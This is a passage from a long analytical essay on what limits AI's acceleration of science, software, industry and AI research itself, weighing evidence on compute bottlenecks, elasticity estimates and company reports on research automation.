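The forecasts that have come true were short-term, and the people who made them had data on one supply chain. TSMC's chairman also controlled the capacity he was forecasting. That makes his success less impressive as a prediction, but it suggests that a supplier's building plans are a good guide to when a shortage will end.

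### Total capacity kept growing

Computing kept growing despite all of these shortages. The capacity of 93 large AI sites that the International Energy Agency has tracked by satellite rose from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. The sites should have about 50 GW once complete.

Newer processors also do more work per watt. CSIS assumes that the power needed for a given amount of computing falls by about a quarter each year. If that held at these sites, their computing capacity grew about fifteenfold in two years. The world's total grew more slowly because it includes older and smaller data centres outside the agency's 93.

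The four designers' spending on components, a broader measure, rose 2.4 times from 2024 to 2025, when packaging and then HBM were scarcest. Some of the increase paid for more expensive memory, or more of it, so the amount of computing may have grown more or less than spending did. Growth would almost certainly have been faster with more HBM, since customers were offering to pay for factories to make it.

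## What more intelligence can and cannot speed up

More processors allow more machine thinking, but that doesn't speed up all work equally. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposes asking about the marginal return to intelligence, meaning how much more progress a little more thinking brings. An air force short of planes, for example, gains little from extra pilots. Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that outdoes Nobel prizewinners in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He then asks what would still hold them back.

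He names five limits. First, some physical processes take a fixed time. Cells take days to grow, and an experiment that builds on another has to wait for its result. Second, the necessary data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and greater intelligence might help mainly by speeding up work on a bigger accelerator. Third, some systems are too complex to predict, because tiny errors grow until the forecast is useless. Fourth, people impose limits through laws, habits and concern for safety. Fifth, physical laws set limits, such as the minimum energy a computation uses.

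Amodei expects most of these limits to slow progress a lot at first and less over time, because AI can find ways around them. For example, a good enough cell model might replace an animal experiment. He guesses that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, since too many experiments would have to work the first time.

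His main evidence is that perhaps half of biology's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that many of these could have come sooner. Biologists knew about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to use it for editing genes. The same few people tend to make several of these discoveries, which he takes as a sign of skill. But successful researchers also attract more money and better students, and using that immune system to edit genes looks more obvious now than it did then.

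### Why adoption may take decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect slower change. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, a guide to their thesis argues that AI does good or harm only when people deploy it. Many limits on its power lie outside the AI, so improving its design can't remove them. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates four stages: inventing a method, turning it into products, early adoption, and adaptation, when organisations and laws change around it. He expects the effects to unfold over decades.

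One of his examples is the electric factory. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Prospect describes two of the pair's examples: driverless cars have arrived slowly, and hospital trials of AI that predicts conditions such as sepsis have often failed.

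Both sides accept that AI's abilities may advance quickly, but neither expects an overnight transformation, and both think limits outside the AI will set the pace. They disagree about how fast anyone can get around those limits, which depends partly on the field. Amodei concentrates on medicine and points out that new treatments generally reach patients once they exist, whereas supersonic flight worked but hardly spread. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where a whole organisation has to change before a tool is much use. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a reply on an economics blog, accepts much of Amodei's essay but holds that human, institutional and legal limits are more restrictive than he thinks.

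Narayanan and Kapoor say neither a disappointing new model nor an impressive one should change anyone's mind about their thesis, because they aren't predicting that AI will stop improving. Testing the thesis fairly therefore requires looking at what happens to finished products after people adopt AI.

### A six-year product

Suppose a company needs one year to design a new product, three years to test it in trials and two years to build a plant to make it. AI makes the design work ten times as fast and shortens the trials by a fifth. The project now takes 0.1 + 2.4 + 2 = 4.5 years instead of six. If the company also builds the plant during the trials, the plant is ready before they end, and the product goes on sale after 2.5 years.

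| | Plant built after the trials | Plant built during the trials |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 6 years | 4 years |
| With AI | 4.5 years | 2.5 years |

In this example, faster thinking saves a year and a half, and reorganising the work saves two years with or without AI. AI speeds the project up 1.3 times before the company reorganises and 1.6 times afterwards. Making the design instant would save only another five weeks.

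Companies can think of building the plant early without AI, but they wait because the product may fail its trials. Suppose two extra years of sales would earn as much as the plant costs, and a plant for a failed product is worthless. Then building early is worthwhile only if the product is more likely than not to pass.

AI could improve those odds by predicting trial results, or reduce the loss by designing a plant that can make several products. So it can speed up thinking directly, but it can only make reorganised work cheaper or safer. Somebody still has to risk the money, as the American government did with vaccine suppliers.

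### Drugs

The trade group BIO and two partners tracked drug programmes from 2011 to 2020. These were the averages.

| Stage | Time | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: safety in a small group | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2: early evidence that the drug works | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3: large comparison | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% |
| All four | 10.5 years | 8% |

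An AI that designed compounds instantly would not shorten the 10.5 years. But Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. A statistical rule of thumb supports him. A trial needs about 16/d² patients per group, where d is the drug's effect divided by the standard deviation of the outcome among patients. That means 400 patients per group when d is 0.2, but only 25 when d is 0.8. If AI finds much stronger drugs, trials will need fewer patients, so companies can finish recruiting sooner.

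A strong effect shortens a trial less when the outcome takes a long time to appear. Covid-19 vaccines went through trials in months partly because so many people were catching the disease. Amodei thinks other drugs might go from start to finish in about a year, but he singles out drugs against ageing as a harder case because ageing takes decades. To test those drugs faster, researchers would need an early measurement that reliably predicts the later result, and they would have to wait for some later results to know that it does.

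AI can also help without shortening any trial, if it finds compounds that are more likely to succeed. In 2024 Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered compounds that had finished phase 1 had succeeded, as had 4 of the 10 that had finished phase 2. If those rates held and success rates at later stages stayed the same, about 18% of compounds would win approval instead of 8%, and the same trials would produce more than twice as many drugs. But with only ten compounds, the true phase 2 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, so AI may not have improved it.

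Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target in a fatal lung-scarring disease and to design a compound against it, rentosertib. The company had a candidate about 18 months after starting. In June 2025 it published a trial in 71 patients. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day could breathe out an average of 98 ml more air than at the start, while the 17 on a placebo could breathe out an average of 20 ml less. This is encouraging, but groups this small can differ by chance, and the drug would still need larger and longer trials.

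A month earlier, another AI company, Recursion, had dropped REC-994, its treatment for a disease of blood vessels in the brain. Early data had looked promising, but longer follow-up didn't confirm the benefit. In December 2025 Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. The pill's designers used physics simulations as well as machine learning, so people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug.

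### Software

Programmers can test most code within minutes, so the physical world hardly slows them down. Code review slows them more. A developer normally submits each change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before it joins the shared code.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Some of that rise may have had other causes, and the paper cautiously estimates that AI itself increased pull requests by a factor of about 1.5. The gain was 44% in code projects started since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it was too small to distinguish from chance.

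The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. The company closed the gap mostly with AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Multiplying these shares by the total shows that pull requests with a written human comment grew only about 1.7 times, not much faster than the number of reviewers. Careful human review therefore stayed about as scarce as before, and the company got past the shortage by skipping such review more often. AI had helped to reorganise the work as well as speed it up, and this took less than ten months, far less time than factories took to reorganise around electric power.

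The change caused no obvious harm. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before. But He and colleagues point out that such measures miss many defects, and a design that is hard to maintain may not cause trouble for years. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Google's DORA research group, which found that organisations using more AI delivered more software but had less stable systems. The study can't show whether AI caused the instability.

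A pull request is several steps away from software that somebody uses. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They compared people who adopted AI tools with similar people a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

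| Output per developer | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain from AI shrinks at each step towards the user. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next. In the two-input formula used earlier for weak links, this value caps output at 1.26 times its original level, however much code AI writes. Their own model has more stages, and AI also helps with some of the later ones.

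Counting releases probably understates the gain somewhat, because a release can contain more improvements than it used to. The figures for use are harder to dismiss. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether many of the extra apps are poor or people have no more time to find and try new ones. Their data also exclude software that companies write for themselves, and app stores would contain few of the small programs that people make for their own use.

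*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counted 16.5 million public commits credited to an AI tool in September 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. It cautions that such counts don't show how much more usable software people produced.

### Mathematics

Mathematicians need no laboratory or customers, so if intelligence alone sets the pace of progress anywhere, it should be in mathematics. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research under the name First Proof and kept their answers encrypted for about a week. OpenAI's researchers at first thought that six of their model's proofs were probably right, but withdrew one after other mathematicians examined them. Most of the experts who read the answers from Google DeepMind's system, Aletheia, judged that it had solved six of the ten, though they disagreed about one proof.

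AI systems have improved, but a correct proof can still be slow to check. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than a grocer's stack of oranges. Twelve referees worked on it for years and finally said they were 99% certain it was correct. Suppose a referee needs two days to check each proof an AI produces. Referees would spend four days per correct proof if half the proofs were right, and twenty days if only a tenth were.

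To address the remaining doubt, Hales and his colleagues translated his proof into a formal language that a computer can check line by line, which took until 2014. AI can now do some of that translation. In late 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle worked for about six hours on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and wrote its proof in Lean, one such language. A computer checked the proof in about a minute.

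Aristotle's proof was valid, but it solved an easier version of the problem than Erdős had probably meant. A person still has to check whether the formal statement matches the question and whether the result is new. In October 2025, OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, when it had found solutions that other people had already published.

Formal proof may ease the checking bottleneck in mathematics more completely than AI review eases it in software. This is because the statement of a theorem specifies exactly what has to be proved, while a program can pass every test and still do something its users don't want.

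### Fewer and better experiments

The evidence from drugs and software mostly comes from people adding AI to an existing process. Optimists argue that the larger gains will come from needing fewer slow steps.

Suppose a laboratory tests one material a month, and one in 50 has the property it wants. Finding a good one takes 50 months on average. If AI picks candidates well enough that one in ten works, the average falls to ten months, though each test is as slow as before. Running ten tests at a time would reduce the average to about one and a half months. Amodei expects many discoveries to be independent enough for this kind of parallel work. Parallel work doesn't help with a series of five one-year experiments in which each depends on the result of the one before.

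Simulation can sometimes replace an experiment. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program, predicts a protein's shape in minutes, when a laboratory might take months to determine it. It could learn to do this because biologists had spent decades measuring about 170,000 protein structures and putting them in a public database. Nobody has comparable data on how a new drug affects a whole human body over ten years. That lack of data may not be permanent, because AI might choose which measurements to collect first.

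A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of the essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objects that nobody can be confident a bottleneck has no way around it. Neither this objection nor Branwen's similar argument about technologies in general shows whether people will find one within a particular decade.

### Robots that build robots

Running more experiments in parallel requires more laboratories, and faster construction requires more builders and machines. If AI could rapidly increase the supply of all of these, many of Amodei's limits would loosen. Researchers at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, call this possibility an industrial explosion. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses how the physical economy might eventually double every week, and how natural resources could limit that growth.

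Forethought expects the process to begin with AI directing manual workers, minute by minute if necessary, while the office workers it has replaced join them. The group estimates that individual workers would become twice as productive, better management would triple output, and the workforce would double, for a total gain of about ten times. Multiplying those figures probably counts some of the gain twice, because a worker's productivity depends partly on how well the company is run. The estimate also assumes enough equipment and materials, but a foundry whose furnace is already full can't make ten times as many castings, however good its workers' instructions are.

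Robots would then take over the physical work, including building more robots. Forethought estimates that the number of robots would at first double in about a year.

One estimate of how fast factories could reproduce themselves starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all of that output were new factories, manufacturing could replace its own capital in about two years. Forethought assumes that AI would make factories two to four times as productive, which would cut this to a year or less.

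That leaves out the time it takes to build a factory. The table includes it, using a simple growth model that is not Forethought's. In this model, all output goes into building new factories, which produce nothing until they are finished and never wear out.

| Time to build a factory | Doubling time at 2022 productivity | Doubling time if AI triples productivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 years | 0.5 years |
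| 1 year | 2.0 years | 1.0 year |
| 2 years | 2.5 years | 1.3 years |

So a one-year doubling is possible on these figures if AI triples productivity and a typical factory takes only a year to build, though many take longer. The calculation also covers only manufacturing, but the new factories would need power stations, mines and ports. A power station needs far more capital per dollar of output than a typical factory.

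The other argument compares a robot's price with the value of the work it does. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* gives a simple version, in which a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour worth $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. Forethought's more cautious version again gives about a year. But recovering the price of a robot is not enough to produce another one, which also requires a factory with spare capacity. And once robots are plentiful, labour will no longer be worth $30 an hour. At $3 an hour, the same robot takes more than a year to pay for itself.

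Forethought's later doubling times, of weeks or days, are much more speculative. They assume that robots keep getting cheaper as their number grows from about 100,000 to 100 trillion, a billionfold increase. That many robots would use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, roughly 500 times as much energy as people use today. The estimate also relies on learning curves that describe cost, and a part that becomes a thousand times cheaper doesn't necessarily take a thousandth of the time to make.

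As a check on the estimate, Forethought points out that fruit flies, which have brains and find their own food, can double their numbers in days. One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* argues in a comment that the estimate is therefore too cautious, because engineers might do better than evolution. They might, but a robot economy would have to make chips, motors and the machines that produce them, while flies only have to make more flies.

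The first doublings matter most for the next couple of decades. Forethought could be far too optimistic about how fast they happen and still be right about the direction. A robot industry that doubled every three years instead of every year would still grow tenfold in a decade.

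## Whether computing power limits AI's acceleration of AI research

A robot industry would need years to multiply, but an AI company can put a better AI system to work almost as soon as it has trained one. If that system helps design a better successor, and the successor does even more research, AI progress could keep speeding up without any new hardware. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion if years of progress happen in months or less.

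*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and an AI agent produces about 500,000 in a research session of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people leading AI companies now employ. The estimate assumes that AI matches expert researchers, costs no more to run than today's systems and is used only for research.

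Whether so many researchers would speed up progress depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. The usual measure is r, roughly how many times software quality doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, but couldn't rule out a value below 1 in two of them. Chan and colleagues used the average of those estimates. In their calculation, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, each later one takes 76% as long as the last, and progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. Their equations leave out computing power, and they can't hold for long because they give infinite progress about two months after that point.

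### Why research needs processors

A researcher with a new idea for training AI models usually has to run experiments to find out whether it works. She trains one small model with the new method and another without it, and if the method helps, she tries it on a larger model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and the rest to the final training of models it released.

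The world's AI computing capacity grows only about 3.3-fold a year, because chips, memory and power plants are slow to build. The number of AI researchers could grow a thousandfold much sooner than computing capacity could. This would be like the pump factory having a thousand times as many designers but nearly the same test bench.

### Forethought's ceilings

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quantifies this objection using the CES formula from the discussion of weak links. Here the inputs are research labour and computing power, equally weighted, and the output is the pace of software progress. Economists' estimates of σ for other parts of the economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87. If computing power is fixed, those values limit progress to between 2 and 100 times today's pace, however many AI researchers a company adds. The table also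 applies the formula to smaller increases in labour.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

The value of 0.71 comes from a study of American factories. Epoch AI cited the study when it argued that a software explosion would soon end. Forethought thinks σ in AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1.

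Forethought considers a ceiling of less than ten times today's pace implausible, because a company with unlimited talent could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and choose better ideas to test. This judgement comes partly from conversations with AI researchers, and nobody has measured the ceiling. Forethought also cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how the pace of progress would change if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast, which is already above the ceiling in the 0.71 row, but only eight people were surveyed and they were guessing.

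Forethought also distrusts the economists' estimates because they come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, and because they count extra workers but not smarter or faster ones. Estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms find new ways to use whatever has become plentiful, and fast-thinking AI might reorganise research within weeks. These are good reasons to doubt the low ceilings, but nobody has seen labour grow a thousandfold while capital stayed fixed, so Forethought's higher values require extrapolating just as far beyond the data.

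Forethought argues that values of σ between 0.83 and 1 give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But the results in the table seem to diverge sooner. With 1,000 times the labour, progress is 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 32 times as fast if σ is 1.

In a research note it describes as rough, Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a software explosion after accounting for limited computing power. It defines a software explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra processors.

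### One set of data, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ inside AI companies instead of using estimates from manufacturing. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, computing power and labor are probably substitutes.

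One version of the analysis uses computing power itself as the research input, and the other uses the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs.

| Data | σ for computing power | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Since 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

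A negative σ makes no economic sense, so Whitfill and Wu read the main estimate in the right-hand column as about zero. That would mean extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The main estimate in the left-hand column implies instead that researchers can easily replace computing power.

An invented example shows how the same facts can produce both answers. Suppose a company's largest training run and its total computing power for research both grow 1,000-fold, while its staff grows tenfold. Wages stay the same, and computing power becomes ten times cheaper. Each employee now has 100 times as much computing power, which is a strong response to a tenfold fall in price, so σ is 2. But if a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the largest run, each experiment now takes 1,000 times as much computing power and costs 100 times as much. The company can run only as many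 experiments as before, so the number per employee falls tenfold. This is a weak response to a 100-fold rise in price, so σ is 0.5.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, whether a software explosion is plausible depends on this choice. If σ is above 1, an explosion depends on the returns to research. If σ is below 1, ideas would have to become so much easier to find as software improves that a fixed team of humans could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. One of their checks puts the left-hand estimate at 0.89, just below 1, but with equal weights the ceiling would still be more than 300 times today's pace.

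The data are too limited to choose between the versions. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing over time, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They based this on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. The Epoch AI estimate for the same year implies that research used nine times as much as training, though the two sources may define training differently. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio never changed. But assuming a fixed ratio also makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant throughout the data, so the right-hand column estimates the effect of a quantity that doesn't vary.

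Data from more companies of the same kind might not help much in choosing between the two versions, because staff, wages and training runs all grew together at these four, and both versions fit the record well. A company that hired many researchers while its computing power stayed the same would be more informative.

### How large an experiment has to be

The two columns differ over whether a small experiment can show what will work in a large model. Forethought argues that more efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same number of processors. Whitfill and Wu point out that the same algorithms also make the largest training runs more powerful. If experiments have to scale with those runs, the number a company can run doesn't change.

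Forethought replies that the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of computing power, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is good evidence against a strict limit, but weaker evidence about how much experiments matter, because the companies also hired many more researchers, who may each have learned more from every experiment.

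The history of AI offers some support for the other side. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves models much more when they are trained with a lot of computing power than when they are trained with little. A laboratory that could run only small experiments might have undervalued it. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that much of the progress in algorithms has followed this pattern. They also suggest that the pattern might not be inevitable, because companies expected to have more computing power every year and so looked for methods that would use it. If computing power stopped growing, companies might look for different methods.

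Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, call the evidence on this point mixed. They note that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and that better predictions may be possible.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues don't need to know σ, because they ask how much more research gets done when AI improves by a given amount, whatever mix of people, agents and experiments produces that research.

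Their model has two feedback loops. Each improvement in algorithms changes how hard the next one is to find, and past evidence suggests it usually becomes harder. Each improvement also makes AI more capable, which lets it do more research. Progress accelerates on its own if, counting both loops, a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%.

To estimate this, they measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. They assume that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. Past data suggest that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. The loop sustains itself if those seven points triple research effort again, or about 15% more research for each point.

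Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers said AI had made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that estimate is probably too high. Even if it were right and AI had added nothing to their productivity before, the gain would be only about 9% per point. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold to reach the threshold. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

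That conclusion is fragile for two reasons. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and most of the gain may have come from the later ones. If the first ten points raised productivity by only a tenth in total, and the last six supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, each of those six raised it by more than 20%. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold a year, for training small models, to tenfold a year, for all improvements together. With research effort still tripling, the threshold rises to about 40% at the low estimate and falls to about 7% at the high one, which the loop would already pass. On the other hand, productivity at human tasks overstates the gain in research as a whole, because research also needs processors.

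Even if AI starts to accelerate AI research, the acceleration could stall. If AI agents lack the judgement to decide what is worth trying, adding more of them will soon mean there is too little human direction for them all. If there are too few processors to run their experiments, additional agents will have to wait. Data could also run short, since some researchers think that most of what people call better algorithms is better training data. Cunningham and colleagues also expect temporary spurts, because AI will help most with work that a computer can check quickly, and the gains from such work can run out. For example, AI can at most double the speed of code that already uses processors at half their capacity.

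### More capable and cheaper to run

Models that measure AI's ability with a single index can miss another possible limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all, from its efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Most earlier models treat enough copies of a weak researcher as equal to a strong one. Taken literally, this implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

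In Tadepalli's model, a software explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a company has to spread the same processors over more tasks. With 1,000 processors and 50 tasks, each task gets 20 processors, but with 100 tasks each gets only 10.

Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return on research, which has to exceed 1.

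| | Central estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The capability estimate uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. Tadepalli combined its growth with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests and found that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. The figure in the table counts only progress from better software. It assumes that METR's test tasks resemble real research, which includes choosing what to work on.

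Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, though Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. But efficiency is also the hardest to estimate. The main estimate, based on the falling price of running AI models, is that efficiency rises about 3.2-fold a year. Another estimate, which counts only training improvements that help models of every size, is about 9% a year. With that figure alone, the efficiency return would be about 0.1.

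*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) also models AI labour as computing power multiplied by efficiency. Ord points out that such a model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour but does not cover changes in intelligence. He treats it as something like a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming smarter. Tadepalli's model gives a reason to be cautious about that lower bound, because more copies of an AI don't help with a task that none of them can do.

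Tadepalli leaves out the computing power that experiments need. Even if both conditions hold, a shortage of experiments could still stop the explosion.

### What AI companies report

AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own research, and most of these measure how much work AI does. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. As with software generally, neither figure measures how much faster the final product improves.

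OpenAI published its own account in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August. Its available computing power had also grown substantially, so the record doesn't show how much AI agents contributed. Agents needed human help at least once in more than half of the tasks they completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours. They did little high-level planning and spent much of their time on coding, monitoring and repairs.

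Fortune (2026) calls OpenAI's account unusually detailed. Still, each company chooses what to measure and publish, and has reasons to want investors and recruits to believe that its research is speeding up. The companies don't claim that AI can already design its own successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this as the end point of a trend, "given enough compute", and adds that "we are not there yet".

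The best outside check comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. According to Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. AI helped mainly by assisting researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

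A doubled pace does not contradict Cunningham and colleagues, because people using better tools can work twice as fast without setting off further acceleration. Anthropic was also adding staff and processors.

METR's result is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's own estimate in the spring that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain the company was seeing, or about a fortyfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that a fivefold speed-up in labour would be enough. In the two-input formula with computing power fixed, Anthropic's figure corresponds to a σ of about 0.5 and Redwood Research's to about 0.74. Much of their dispute may therefore be about how far labour can replace experiments. METR's result fits Redwood Research's guess better, unless AI's help grew about tenfold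 within a few months or METR's well-specified tasks overstate progress as a whole.

### Telling a compute limit from a shortage of judgement

If adding AI agents stops helping, the cause could be too few processors for experiments or too few people who know which experiments to run. An AI company could investigate by giving some research teams many more agents, others much more computing power for experiments, and others more senior researchers.

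| What the team gets | If experiments are the limit | If human judgement is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| More AI agents | little gain | little gain |
| More computing power for experiments | large gain | little gain |
| More senior researchers | little gain | large gain |

The first row is the same in both columns, so figures on how much work agents do can't distinguish between the two explanations. Most of what the companies publish is figures of this kind. A large gain from extra computing power in teams whose senior staff stayed the same would distinguish between the two explanations.

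Cunningham and colleagues propose a similar experiment, in which a company randomly assigns labour and computing power to teams. They admit it would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

However, doubling labour may be too small a change to show how well labour can replace computing power. With equal weights, doubling labour raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 47% if σ is 2.58, and random variation in real research could easily hide this difference. A tenfold increase in labour multiplies output by 1.8 if σ is 0.5 and by 4.6 if σ is 2.58.

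Ordinary company records could also help. Cunningham and colleagues, like Chan and colleagues, want to know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents. Agents and experiments compete for the same processors, so a company's choice between them shows which it thinks is scarcer. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1%, so most of the processors may still be running experiments. But the shift suggests that OpenAI expected more from extra labour than from the experiments it gave up. This and the agents' frequent need for help suggest that skilled work was scarcer than experiments at OpenAI in mid-2026, though a much larger number of agents could reverse that.

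## Ways to forecast when the binding constraint is unknown

A forecaster can estimate how likely a target is to be met without knowing which constraint will bind, by estimating the chance that every constraint will allow it. For example, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* examines four limits on training runs. The forecaster can give each limit a range, draw one value at random from each range, keep the lowest, and repeat this thousands of times. Her estimate is the share of repetitions in which the lowest value meets the target. If the limits are independent, she can instead multiply the chances that each one allows the target.

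Under the assumptions used earlier, power has a 50% chance of allowing a run of 2e29 FLOP by 2030, chips have an 80% chance, and data has an 82% chance. Latency is almost certain to allow it. The chance that all four allow it is about 32%.

That still assumes Epoch AI's list is complete. Suppose there is a 30% chance that another serious limit is missing from it, and that this limit would be as tight and as uncertain as power. It would then have a 15% chance of blocking the run, which lowers the overall chance to about 28%.

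| Size of run (FLOP) | Power only | All four limits | With the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2e28 | 90% | 85% | 82% |
| 1e29 | 65% | 51% | 45% |
| 2e29 | 50% | 32% | 28% |
| 2e30 | 10% | 1% | 1% |

In this example, going from one limit to four changes the result more than the allowance for an unlisted limit does. Doubling the chance of an unlisted limit to 60% would lower the result for 2e29 only to 23%. The assumption of independence matters more, because without it the chance before the allowance could be as high as 50%.

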